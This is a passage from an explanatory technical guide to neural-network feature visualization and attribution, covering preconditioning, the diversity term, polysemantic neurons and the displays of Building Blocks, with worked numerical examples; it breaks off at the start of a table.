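Some researchers had smoothed the gradient rather than the image. Øygard blurred the gradient in 2015, and a year later Mordvintsev split it into bands, from coarse to fine, and rescaled each one. These methods resemble the frequency penalties but behave differently over a long optimization run.

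Suppose that at every step the gradient adds 1 to the strength of a slow wave and of a fast one, and that a blur multiplies the slow wave's strength by 0.99 and the fast one's by 0.5. If we blur the image at each step, the slow wave levels off at 100 and the fast one at 2, because at those values the blur removes exactly what the gradient adds. If we blur the gradient instead, the slow wave grows by 0.99 per step and the fast one by 0.5. The fast wave grows more slowly, but both can reach any strength given enough steps.

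*Feature Visualization* identifies this as preconditioning, a standard optimization technique. Smoothing the gradient is the same as running ordinary gradient ascent in different coordinates, where some directions are longer and take more steps to cross. According to the contribution notes, Mordvintsev discovered how much normalizing the gradient's frequencies helped, and Olah worked out this interpretation. The notes describe the section on preconditioning as probably the article's biggest technical contribution.

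The article's coordinates have two parts, one of which deals with space. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so changing them separately is a poor way to make a natural image. The article therefore describes the image by the strengths of its waves, which a Fourier transform calculates. Slow waves are much stronger than fast ones in photographs, so the article scales the waves to give all frequencies equal energy in typical images. *Optimization Visualization* (ryanholbrook, 2021), a script with parts adapted from Lucid, multiplies each adjustable number by 1/f, where f is the frequency.

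This affects each step twice. Let z be the adjustable number for a wave of frequency f, and let c = z/f be the wave's strength in the image. If g is the slope of the activation with respect to c, then the slope with respect to z is g/f. A step of size ε changes z by εg/f, and so it changes c by

Δc = (1/f) · (εg/f) = εg/f²

When the slopes are equal, plain gradient ascent therefore moves the wave at f = 8 only 1/64 as much as the wave at f = 1.

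The published images were made with Adam, which changes the ratio. Adam adjusts for the size of recent gradients, so the factor 1/f in the gradient cancels and only the factor between z and c remains. With steady gradients, the wave at f = 8 therefore moves about 1/8 as far as the wave at f = 1, even when its slope is larger.

The optimizer may also contribute to the noise in the article's opening figure. *Feature Visualization* includes a figure comparing the steepest directions under different measures of distance. If distance means the largest change to any single pixel, the steepest step moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its slope, which the article notes increases high frequencies. Adam's first step in pixel coordinates is such a step, so some of the speckle might come from Adam and not from the network, although the checkerboards in the gradient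 would remain.

The other part of the change removes the correlation between colour channels. A pixel's red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together, and the Fourier transform does not change that. "Feature Visualization" measures the covariance matrix Σ of these values in the training images and uses a Cholesky decomposition to write it as LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal. The optimization loop adjusts uncorrelated numbers u and computes the colours as Lu.

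With two colours of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the result is

Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1],  L = [1, 0; 0.8, 0.6]

where a semicolon starts a new row. Raising the first number in u by 1 raises red by 1 and green by 0.8, as in a typical photograph. A plain gradient step in these coordinates changes the colours by εΣg. If the gradient asks for more of both colours, g = (1, 1), the change is ε(1.8, 1.8). If it asks for more red and less green, g = (1, −1), the change is only ε(0.2, −0.2). Brightness moves nine times as fast as this colour contrast, which makes garish colours less likely.

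The script by ryanholbrook splits Σ using a square root from a singular value decomposition, not a Cholesky matrix. Its table is named for that square root and has nonzero entries above the diagonal. The choice makes no difference for plain gradient ascent, because only Σ appears in the step. It can matter with Adam, which treats each coordinate separately, so a student who replaces one decomposition with the other may get slightly different pictures.

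### The published recipe

The note in *Feature Visualization* that sets 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05 also specifies the decorrelated Fourier coordinates and a series of transformations. At each step the loop applies them in this order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor drawn at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
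4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees drawn at random from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

The network then processes the altered image, and the gradient passes back through the transformations to the numbers that Adam adjusts. So the recipe combines transformation robustness with preconditioning, and the article's final figure suggests that the two work better together than preconditioning does alone. The recipe uses no total variation penalty or learned prior.

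The note is detailed enough to be useful, but a student still has to choose the image size and the strength of the starting noise. Lucent, a version of Lucid for the PyTorch library, by default uses the Fourier and colour coordinates, applies the 1/f scaling, and draws the starting numbers with a standard deviation of 0.01.

Researchers still use most of these remedies, in different combinations. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) combines Fourier and colour coordinates with added pixel noise over 2,048 steps. *SALVE* (2025) uses total variation, a penalty on large pixel values, and random transformations. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the newer method MACO holds the strength of every frequency at the dataset average and adjusts only the positions of the waves.

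In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) compared several of the remedies on a diffusion model, a system that generates images by removing noise in stages. They tested 30 raw channels and 30 features from a sparse autoencoder, which separates mixed activations into cleaner ones, and judged the images by eye. Scaling the gradient by 1/f improved or matched the result in nearly every comparison, and mild transformations helped both groups. Total variation and gradient smoothing helped the raw channels, but the autoencoder's features were very sensitive to smoothing, so the final settings for those features omit both. The results support the general approach of the 2017 article but suggest that its exact settings may not suit another network.

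A clean image is a practical success, but the network may not process it the way it processes a photograph. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) investigated whether it does.

### Does preconditioning only save time?

Feature Visualization leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search for an image that plain gradient ascent would eventually reach, or also regularizes by leading the search to a different image.

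In theory, a reversible change of coordinates can't move the peaks of the activation, because an image that no small change would improve has that property in any coordinates. But a search with a limited number of steps may never reach a peak. Suppose there is a single peak, where a slow wave (f = 1) and a fast wave (f = 8) both have strength 1, and the slope for each wave equals its remaining distance from 1. Starting from 0, with a step size of 0.1 and the 1/f² factor, the slow wave reaches 0.88 after 20 steps and the fast one 0.03. After 2,000 steps they are at 1.00 and 0.96. Someone who stops early gets a smooth image and may conclude that the preconditioner regularizes, although a longer search would bring the fine detail back.

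When there are several peaks, the choice of coordinates can also determine which one the search reaches. Each peak has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the search ends at that peak, and stretching the space changes these basins.

The article has one observation on each side. Gradient ascent keeps improving the image as the number of steps grows exponentially, so it seems slow rather than stuck. But the preconditioner seems to reduce high frequencies even with every other remedy turned off. This second observation is weaker than it looks, because high frequencies would also be low if they hadn't had time to grow. The coordinates may also change the starting point. In ryanholbrook's script, random starting numbers pass through the 1/f scaling, so the search begins from soft clouds rather than pixel static.

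Google Research's short notice of *Feature Visualization* makes a stronger claim than the article, presenting the limits of earlier images as largely optimization problems that standard techniques can solve. This fits the view that the plain search is too slow. A year later, *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* listed easier optimization and altered basins of attraction as two separate reasons why coordinates matter. It illustrates the second with a toy problem in which two variables can each settle at 1 or −1. Adding a shared component to both makes them more likely to settle at the same value, even with the same objective. Zhu and Cangelosi also mention both effects, but say only that Fourier coordinates may alter the basins.

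The experiments by Szokalski and Modrzejewski indirectly support the idea that basins matter. For every channel they tested, the search ended in high-frequency noise unless it began from an image that the diffusion model had already generated with the chosen feature turned up. At least in that model, then, whether a search finds a picture at all can depend on where it starts. For GoogLeNet, a more direct test would start both searches from the same image, run them until neither improves, and compare the high frequencies that remain. Olah and his coauthors report no such test, and they caution that differences in settings make a fair comparison hard.

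## How does the article show that a single image of a neuron can mislead?

A clean synthetic image can still give the wrong idea of a neuron, because optimization produces a single extreme example. A neuron may respond to several kinds of input, called facets, and the image may show only one of them. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that photographs from a dataset have an advantage here, because they are varied and include some that excite the neuron only moderately. Optimization gives one very positive example and, if the researcher minimizes the activation instead, one very negative one.

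Starting again from different noise rarely shows what else a neuron responds to, because different random starts often end in similar images, as Nguyen and colleagues report in their survey. Erhan and colleagues saw the same thing in 2009 and took it as a good sign, but the runs may agree only because they all reach the same maximum of the neuron's activation.

*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two kinds of cell from the brain's visual cortex. A simple cell responds to a patch of stripes only if the stripes fall in the right place, while a complex cell responds wherever they fall. In a realistic model of a complex cell, the response peaks at one placement but stays above 80 percent of that maximum at all the others. Optimization finds the peak and produces an image of one patch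 of stripes, just as it does for the simple cell, so the two images don't show how the cells differ.

### Two earlier ways to get several images

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, looked for variety within a class, such as close and distant views of a pool table. They sorted a class's training images into "styles" by their activations in the layer just before the logits. Then they maximized the class logit as usual, but let only the neurons active in one style pass the gradient back to the image. Without this restriction, they argued, the result is a composite of parts from different styles. (*Feature Visualization* describes the method as optimizing for the centres of clusters, which isn't quite right, since the objective was still the class logit.)

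*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* changes the starting image instead. For each class, it takes about 1,300 training photographs, lays them out on a plane according to their activations, and divides them into ten clusters. It averages the 15 photographs nearest each cluster's centre and starts the optimization from that blurry average. For the "grocery store" class, the resulting images showed rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. The network ranked "custard apple" or "fig" above "grocery store" for some of the produce images.

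However, the starting image doesn't always determine the result. A search that started from a stuffed pepper produced a whole one. For one neuron in a hidden layer, searches that started from a photocopier and a truck both produced a yellow dog. Failures like these are hard to interpret because the network may never have learned about stuffing, or the search may lead to a whole pepper from more starting points. The researcher also has to choose the number of clusters by hand, so ten images per class don't show that the class has ten facets.

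Both methods depend on photographs to find the facets, so they can miss any that the dataset lacks. *Feature Visualization* instead aims to get the variety from the optimization itself.

### The diversity term

The loop optimizes several images at once instead of one, and the objective includes a diversity term that rewards differences between them. Mordvintsev introduced this idea and Olah refined its use.

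This requires a measure of difference. Comparing pixels would be a poor choice, because the same ball in two places would count as two very different images. *Feature Visualization* borrows a measure from style transfer, the Gram matrix, which has one entry for each pair of channels i and j in a layer:

G_ij = Σ_{x,y} layer_n[x,y,i] · layer_n[x,y,j]

An entry is large when both channels fire strongly at the same positions. The sum runs over all positions, so the matrix records which channels fire together but not where. The diversity term compares the matrices of every pair of images a and b:

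C_diversity = − Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} (vec(G_a) · vec(G_b)) / (‖vec(G_a)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)

Here vec writes a matrix as one long list of numbers, and the double bars stand for the length of that list as a vector. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if their entries have the same proportions and 0 if they have no overlap.

Suppose a layer has two channels and five positions. In one image, channel 1 has an activation of 1 at four positions and channel 2 has an activation of 1 at the fifth. The channels are never active at the same position, so the Gram matrix has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In another image the channels swap roles, so the diagonal is 1 and 4. Written as lists, the matrices are (4, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 4). Their dot product is 4 + 4 = 8 and each has length √17, so their similarity is 8/17, or about 0.47. The double sum counts the pair twice,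 once in each order, so the diversity term is about −0.94, compared with −2 for two identical images.

Doubling every activation in one image would multiply its Gram matrix by four but leave the similarity unchanged, so the loop can't satisfy the term just by making one image's activations larger than the other's.

The loop maximizes the sum of the activations plus w times the diversity term, so the result depends on the weight w. Suppose two identical images each reach an activation of 10, while the two different images above each reach 9. The totals are 20 − 2w and 18 − 0.94w, so the different images score higher once w is above about 1.9. A small weight gives copies of the same image, and a very large one gives different images that barely activate the neuron. The formula's note doesn't give a value for w.

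Nguyen and colleagues raise this problem in their survey. They ask how different the images should be and by which measure, and they count the diversity term among several methods that have had limited success. (They describe it as a comparison of pixels, although the article's own formula compares activations.)

Cadena and colleagues, who developed a similar method at about the same time, raise the weight as far as they can while keeping the average activation above 90 percent of the maximum. In one layer of VGG-19, this at least doubled the distance between the two most similar images in a set, and increased it up to 100 times for some units. Units in a network with random weights showed much less variety, which is good evidence that the trained network had learned to respond to the different images.

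Their method also uses the distance between the two closest images rather than a total over all pairs. They warn that an average can be high even when the images form two groups of near-duplicates, and the sum in *Feature Visualization* can have the same flaw. Take four images with Gram matrices diag(cos θ, sin θ). With θ at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, all four images differ and the diversity term is about −7.2. With two images at 0 degrees and two at 90, it is −4, so maximizing the term favors two pairs of duplicates. This may happen less often in practice, because a real layer has hundreds of channels, which give four images much more room to differ.

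The choice of measure also determines which kinds of variety a learner can see. Cadena and colleagues compare activations position by position, and found units that respond to a texture, such as a dark grid, wherever its lines fall. A Gram matrix discards position, so the diversity term does not reward moving the grid. The channel objective also hides this property, because it sums the detector's responses over all positions.

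### Is it a dog's head or fur?

The best lesson in this part of *Feature Visualization* uses unit 143 of mixed4a. The reader first sees one synthetic image with a pair of eyes and edges that all curve downwards, so the obvious guess is that the unit detects the top of a dog's head.

The article then shows several images made with the diversity term. Some have no eyes, and one has edges that curve upwards. If the unit required the top of a head, these images shouldn't activate it much. They all have the texture of fur, so the article revises its guess to fur and then turns to the photographs that activate the unit most. These broadly support the new guess, and one shows a spoon whose texture and colour resemble dog fur.

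The spoon is the most useful photograph in the set. A picture of a dog fits both guesses, since most dogs have heads and fur, but a spoon has no head at all. It also shows that the unit responds to a certain look, whether or not there is an animal in the picture. A student can reuse the procedure on any channel:

1. Write down a guess from the single image.
2. Work out what the guess rules out.
3. Make varied images and see whether any of them break the guess.
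4. Check the revised guess against photographs, and look hardest at the odd ones.

A detail's absence from these images is better evidence than its presence. If an image without eyes excites the unit strongly, the unit doesn't need eyes. But eyes that appear in a varied image may have nothing to do with the unit, because Olah and his coauthors found that optimizing images to differ from one another can add unrelated artifacts, including eyes. The article doesn't report how strongly each varied image excited unit 143, so a student who repeats the exercise should print those numbers. The photographs are also a limited test, since they are the ones that excite the unit most. A stricter test would choose pictures based on the guess, some of fur and some of dogs' heads with little visible fur, and compare the activations.

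For unit 97 of the same layer, the diversity term reveals four different curvy patterns. The effect can be more striking in higher layers, where the images may show different whole objects. Unit 9 of mixed5a responds to balls, and its varied images show several types. These images also show that the differences can be unnatural, another fault that Olah and his coauthors admit. A person would want footballs in one image and golf or tennis balls in another, but the diversity term rewards any difference in the Gram matrices, including one between two impossible hybrids. The authors accept that methods based on a dataset, such as that of Wei and colleagues, can separate the types more naturally, though these methods may reveal less about how the network behaves on other data.

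### When the facets have nothing in common

Fur and balls are still coherent ideas, but the varied images for unit 55 of mixed4e show cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, with no obvious concept that covers them all. *Feature Visualization* concludes that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

Olah and colleagues returned to this neuron in *Zoom In* and described it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. In their terms, every polysemantic neuron is multifaceted, but a multifaceted neuron need not be polysemantic. For example, a neuron that detects dogs' heads from the left and from the right responds to two facets of one idea. By the same standard, the ball neuron is multifaceted but not polysemantic.

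Olah and colleagues reject the idea that cats and cars share some subtle property that people overlook, because the synthetic images show eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate patterns rather than a blend. This is a reasonable use of feature visualization, though it relies on a person to judge from the pictures which patterns are unrelated.

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* describes a neuron whose image seems to combine a turtle with a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activate it most include turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks, so it might detect "something underwater". Two other visualization methods did not settle whether the neuron mixes separate concepts or represents one abstract concept.

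*Zoom In* also suggests why a network would form such neurons. Layer mixed4c has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no equally clean car detector, and the car signal is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, they can be distinguished in later layers by the overall pattern of activations.

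Polysemantic neurons make it much harder to trace a network's reasoning. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Sparse autoencoders are a later way to address this problem. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) uses them to split some of GoogLeNet's polysemantic neurons into cleaner features.

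Unit 55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts, has become a standard teaching example. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introduction for newcomers, uses it, for example.

### From neurons to directions

If single neurons are sometimes the wrong units, combinations of neurons might be better. *Feature Visualization* introduces these combinations geometrically. Each channel is one axis of activation space, and each combination of activations is a vector in that space. A single neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis.

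Suppose neuron A is polysemantic, with an activation of 1 for both cats and cars, while neuron B has an activation of 0 for cats and 1 for cars. The difference A − B is 1 for cats and 0 for cars, so the direction (1, −1) responds only to cats. The network may therefore contain a clean cat signal even though A also responds to cars.

The optimization loop can produce an image for a direction as easily as for a neuron, because a weighted sum of activations is also a single number it can maximize. When Olah and his coauthors add a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron and maximize the sum, they get a black and white mosaic. They compare this to arithmetic with word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

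The interactive figure makes an abstract idea easy to grasp, but maximizing a sum doesn't guarantee that both neurons fire, since a total of 10 could be 5 + 5 or 10 + 0. Both properties are visible in the mosaic, but for a less obvious pair, a student would need to look at the two activations separately.

Activating a second neuron along with the first can also vary the image. Nguyen and colleagues mention that activating "bird" with "apron" and "bird" with "candles" gives two quite different birds.

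Another figure interpolates between two neurons. Its objective is

(1 − t) · a₁ + t · a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the two channel objectives and t rises from 0 to 1. At t = 0.25, for example, the image depends three parts on the first channel and one part on the second. The formula alone would give a series of images whose objects jump around from one to the next. The authors therefore add a small term that keeps the activations of lower layers similar across the series, and they build the images partly from shared coordinates so that objects line up. This makes the figure much easier to follow, but it means that some of the smoothness comes from these additions. A learner shouldn't conclude that the network itself passes smoothly from one feature to the other.

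### Are neurons better than random directions?

In the geometric view, any set of perpendicular axes can describe activation space, so it isn't obvious that the neurons' own axes should mean more than others. *Feature Visualization* mentions two findings on this question that seem to conflict.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found no distinction between individual high-level units and random combinations of them. They collected the images that most activated a unit, did the same for a random direction, and judged by eye that the images in each set had something in common. The test's weakness is that people are good at finding a common theme in a handful of pictures.

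In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced human judgement of what a channel detects with a calculated score. They assembled images in which people had labelled the regions showing more than a thousand concepts, such as colours, materials, parts and objects. For each channel, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5 percent and compared these with the labelled regions for each concept. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover, and a channel counts as a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04.

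Bau and colleagues then rotated the axes of a 256-channel layer in AlexNet, an older image classifier that they had trained on photographs of places. After a random rotation, the axes matched 80 percent fewer distinct concepts. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. If the original network computes g(f(x)) and Q is the rotation, then applying g to QᵀQf(x) gives exactly the same answers. So the layer works equally well for classification with either set of axes, but the concepts line up much better with the original neurons.

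Olah and his coauthors say their experience broadly agrees with both findings, since random directions often seem interpretable to them, but less often than neurons do. This is a fair way to reconcile the findings, because an 80 percent drop still leaves some matches, and a direction can look meaningful to a person without matching a label on a fixed list. Readers can't judge from the figure of random directions how often such directions are interpretable, because the authors picked its examples for being interpretable.

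Later work mostly supports the view that neurons are special to some degree. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares small image classifiers trained from different random starting weights, and finds that their channels match one another better than rotated axes do. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on twelve language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. The average correlation between matched units from different models was 0.27, and a random rotation reduced it to 0.25. This drop was small but appeared in every pair. They also report that Khosla and colleagues found the same tendency in networks for vision and hearing.

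One likely reason is that the network replaces negative totals with zero in each channel separately, which gives the channel axes a role that no other directions have.

Neurons do better than random directions, but some other directions do better still. De Varda and colleagues found rotations that matched the models much better than the original axes did. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared neurons in an image classifier with directions they found by clustering the activation vectors of many images and taking the centre of each cluster. To score a direction, they took the five images that activated it most and used another network to measure how similar those images looked. The cluster directions scored higher than the neurons, even when the clustering used only the more interpretable half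 of the neurons.

This partly answers the 2017 article's open question of whether any directions are particularly meaningful. The evidence is limited because Klindt and colleagues mainly studied one early layer of a network trained on small photographs, and their automatic score agrees only moderately with human judgments. The score also rewards similarity, which may favour clustering because clustering groups images that the network treats as similar.

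## How does Building Blocks connect what neurons detect with what the network decides?

Many of GoogLeNet's neurons respond to something a person can recognise, so a researcher can use them to describe how the network handles one photograph. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* does this for a photograph of a puppy and a kitten, for which "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" are both reasonable labels. Its displays show how features such as the puppy's floppy ears raise one label's logit or lower the other's.

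### Pictures as names for neurons

In layer mixed4d, each position in the photograph has an activation vector of 528 numbers. Koop's university lecture slides, *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), reproduce a figure in which the largest numbers at one position are 886, 599, 328 and 303. A reader can see from these numbers that some channels fired more strongly than others, but not what any of them detected. In the Google blog post *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan call a finding like "neuron 538 fired a little bit" unhelpful even to experts. They want a display that lets a person see that the floppy ear detector fired.

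A semantic dictionary does this by pairing each activation with a synthetic image of the neuron that produced it. A notebook from Lucid builds one in four steps:

1. Make a synthetic image of every channel in the layer. This takes a few hours on a graphics processor, so the notebook downloads finished images for GoogLeNet.
2. Run the photograph through the network and record the layer's activations.
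3. At each position, sort the activations and keep the four largest.
4. When the reader points at a position, show the images of those four channels, with a bar for each activation.

The images are therefore the same for every photograph, and the puppy and the kitten affect only which images appear and their bars. A beginner can easily mistake the floppy ear in the display for an enlargement of the puppy's own ear. The display also leaves out the other 524 channels at that position.

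Olah and his coauthors argue that a label like "floppy ear", though it takes less space than a picture, loses information. GoogLeNet has several floppy ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy and how long the ear should be and what should surround it. A single label would hide these differences. People also have no good word for some patterns they recognise, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, and the network may have learned patterns that no person has noticed. For a network that processes sound, the entries would be audio clips instead of pictures.

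This is a good argument against using one-word labels alone, but a picture doesn't remove the problem. Readers still have to decide what the picture shows, and most will name it, as the article does whenever it mentions floppy ears. For a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, a single picture may show only the cats. A verbal description can also be tested, an advantage the article doesn't mention. If a channel is supposed to detect floppy ears but doesn't respond to a clear photograph of them, the description is wrong. A student could write a short guess beside each picture and then look for photographs that disprove it.

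### The photograph as a grid of synthetic images

A semantic dictionary divides a position into separate channels. Olah and his coauthors also draw the position as a whole, with one synthetic image for the entire activation vector. If v is the activation vector from the photograph and a is the activation vector of the image under construction, the optimization loop maximizes the dot product

v · a = Σ_z v_z a_z

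In Koop's example, the channel with an activation of 886 counts about one and a half times as much as the one with 599. The image shows what those channels respond to in combination. As with the sum of two neurons, though, a high total doesn't guarantee that every channel contributes.

Repeating this for all 14 by 14 positions in mixed4d gives 196 images, arranged in the same layout as the photograph. Grids for earlier layers show mostly edges and textures. In the mixed4d grid, ears and snouts appear roughly where the animals have them. Comparing these grids is probably the quickest way to show a newcomer how a network builds up features over several layers.

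The grid looks more orderly than 196 separate searches would make it. According to Lucid's *Activation Grids*, a notebook for this part of the article, separate searches often give incoherent results, with some dog snouts facing left and others right. The notebook's improved version therefore sorts the activation vectors into six overlapping groups and builds each picture i from

0.7 · own image_i + 0.5 · Σ_j g_ij · shared image_j

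where g_ij is the strength of group j at position i. The loop can still turn each picture into anything, but positions with similar activations now tend to get similar pictures. The result is easier to read, but a row of snouts all facing left is no evidence that the activations record which way a snout faces.

The images also don't show how strongly the network responded. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have lengths 5 and 10, but the same image maximizes both dot products, because doubling a vector doubles every image's score. Building Blocks therefore makes the area of each cell proportional to the length of its vector, which shrinks the empty background and makes the animals stand out.

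A large cell means only that the channels there fired strongly. The cells over the kitten's face may be large without adding anything to the "Labrador retriever" score, so finding what mattered for the label requires attribution.

### Activation times gradient

The article's rule for attribution is short. To estimate how much a neuron contributed to a logit, multiply its activation by the rate at which the logit rises as the activation rises:

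c_i = a_i · ∂s_k/∂a_i

Here a_i is the activation of neuron i and s_k is the logit for class k. The gradient comes from the same backward pass used to produce synthetic images, but it stops at a hidden layer instead of continuing to the pixels.

Suppose two neurons have activations of 2 and 0.5 on a photograph, and the gradients of the "Labrador retriever" logit with respect to those activations are 0.3 and −0.4. Their contributions are 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.2, so the first neuron raises the logit and the second lowers it. We couldn't tell the direction of either effect from the activations alone. If we looked only at the gradients, we might think the second neuron mattered more, since 0.4 is larger than 0.3, but it contributes less because its activation is much weaker.

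A contribution of 0.6 means the logit would drop by about 0.6 if the neuron's activation fell to zero. This linear approximation assumes that the slope at the current activation stays the same down to zero. After mixed5b, GoogLeNet only averages each channel over the positions and takes weighted sums, so the slope is constant and the estimate is exact. For an earlier layer, the signal passes through more steps where the slope can change.

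The rule fails when the effect of one input depends on the value of another. For example, suppose the output is a × b, with a = 2 and b = 3. The gradient with respect to a is 3, so the credit for a is 2 × 3 = 6. The gradient with respect to b is 2, so the credit for b is 3 × 2 = 6. The credits add up to 12, but the output is 6.

Each credit is correct as a prediction of what removing that input would do, since setting either input to zero reduces the output by 6. But it is a mistake to read the credits as shares of the output, because there is no obvious way to divide the output between the inputs. If a rises from 0 to 2 while b is still 0, the output doesn't change, and the later rise in b appears to produce all 6. The reverse happens if b rises first. The article calls this "path-dependent" attribution in its section on trust.

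Another method, integrated gradients, raises all the inputs together from a baseline and adds up the effect of each along the way. In this example, with a baseline of zero, a and b each get a credit of 3. Bau Lab's teaching page *Salience Maps* explains that the credits always add up to the output minus the baseline output. So they can serve as shares, although they depend on the choice of baseline and the straight path from it.

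GoogLeNet doesn't multiply activations together in the layers from mixed3a on, but a detector that needs two inputs at once creates a similar problem. For example, a detector might add a and b, subtract 4, and replace a negative result with zero. With a = 2 and b = 3, it outputs 1. Both gradients are 1, so the rule gives credits of 2 and 3. Removing either input would reduce the output by only 1, so this time the credits don't even predict the effect of removal.

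The rule can also give too little credit. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, from a university course on language models, teaches the same formula as "input × gradient" and warns that it still suffers from saturation, where a function becomes flat. Suppose an output rises with a neuron's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays at 1. At an activation of 2, the gradient is zero, so the neuron gets no credit, even though removing its activation would lower the output from 1 to 0. A floppy ear that is more than clear enough could likewise get a low score.

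Olah and his coauthors call the rule fairly simple and say the exact choice doesn't matter for the article, because the same displays could use almost any other attribution method. They are right about the displays, but the specific findings about the puppy do depend on the rule, and the article doesn't repeat the analysis with a different one.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of attribution method matters less than it seems. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) points out that researchers had compared methods that explain a whole network with methods that explain only its last layers, which is an easier task. When all the methods were compared at the same layer, the performance differences between some of them essentially disappeared. This supports the decision to work with hidden layers, but it also shows that attribution from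 mixed4d leaves out how the network got from pixels to mixed4d. Readers need the synthetic images to understand that part.

### What is wrong with a heat map over pixels?

Olah and his coauthors object to the usual saliency map because a single pixel is a poor unit of analysis. Its effect depends on the pixels around it, a small change in brightness or contrast alters it, and it is very far from an idea like "Labrador retriever". They also object that the map shows only one class at a time and doesn't let the reader examine a particular spot more closely.

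The activation-times-gradient rule gives another reason to prefer hidden layers. It always assigns a contribution of zero to an input of zero. This makes sense for a channel, where zero means that the detector found nothing, but a pixel value of zero may just mean black, and a black nose could be important for recognising a dog.

The article therefore divides a hidden layer by position and adds up the contributions of all the channels at each one, so the map shows whether the things detected there mattered, rather than whether a pixel's colour did. It does this for all 1,000 classes, which makes 196,000 scores in mixed4d. That is too many to print, so the display compresses each position's thousand scores into a colour and overlays the colours on the grid of synthetic images. When the reader points at a position, a legend lists the classes it supports most.

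The same rule works between two hidden layers. The display uses the gradient of activations in a later layer instead of the gradient of a logit, so the reader can see which positions in mixed4a contributed to the ear in mixed4d.

According to the caption that Koop reproduces, ears, snouts and heads mostly have the expected effects in the later layers, but the puppy's lower snout in mixed4d also supports "tennis ball" and "granny smith apple". This is the most interesting result in the figure, and a saliency map made only for "Labrador retriever" could not have revealed it. Perhaps many training photographs show dogs with balls in their mouths, much as the dumbbells of 2015 came with arms, but the article doesn't test an explanation. A student could cover the snout and check whether the "tennis ball" logit drops.

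### Smoothing the gradient

The maps by position use a modified gradient because checkerboards from GoogLeNet's max pooling and skipped positions would otherwise dominate the displays. Olah and his coauthors divide each patch's gradient in proportion to its activations, instead of giving it all to the largest one. For a patch with activations 4, 3, 2 and 1, the gradients become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 instead of 1, 0, 0 and 0. They then cancel the remaining checkerboards and refer readers to the code for that step.

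The map uses a smoothed gradient instead of the network's true gradient, which can itself overstate an activation's effect. Removing the activation of 4 would lower the maximum to 3, a loss of 1. The true gradient gives that activation an attribution of 4 × 1 = 4, and the smoothed one gives it 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, which is closer. But the smoothed gradient also gives the activation of 3 an attribution of 0.9, although removing it alone would change nothing. The earlier finding that a gradient without its high frequencies predicts nearby outputs almost as well suggests that the smoothing does little harm, but Olah and his coauthors don't measure its effect.

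In the PyTorch forum question *How can I more efficiently reduce noise in the gradient*, a user adapts an older TensorFlow version of this technique that replaces the maximum with the sum of the squared activations divided by the sum of the activations, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. According to a comment, this allocates gradients in proportion to the activations. But differentiating the expression for the patch above gives slopes of about 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. These are in the right order but aren't proportional to the activations, and the weakest activation gets a negative slope. Checking this on a small patch is a sensible first step for anyone who reimplements the displays.

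Checkerboards in hidden layers are still a practical concern. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) developed several ways to reduce them for networks that detect tumours in tissue samples, and also tested these methods on ImageNet classifiers.

### By position or by channel?

A map by position shows where the evidence is, but it combines everything detected there. The article also divides the layer by channel, adding up each channel's contributions over all positions. This shows which detectors mattered, but not where they fired.

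Both sums can hide something important. Suppose a layer has only two positions and two channels, with these contributions to "Labrador retriever":

| Position | Floppy ear channel | Fur channel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitten | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The map by position shows zero at the kitten because two contributions cancel there. The list by channel gives fur a score of zero because fur counts for the label in one place and against it in another. Both sets of totals together still aren't enough to recover the table, because a single contribution of 1.5 from the floppy ear channel at the puppy would give the same totals.

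The article's opening figure divides mixed4d by channel and compares the two labels. Koop's slides preserve the scores for the three channels that most favour each label:

| Channel | Score for "Labrador retriever" | Score for "tiger cat" | Net evidence | Favours |
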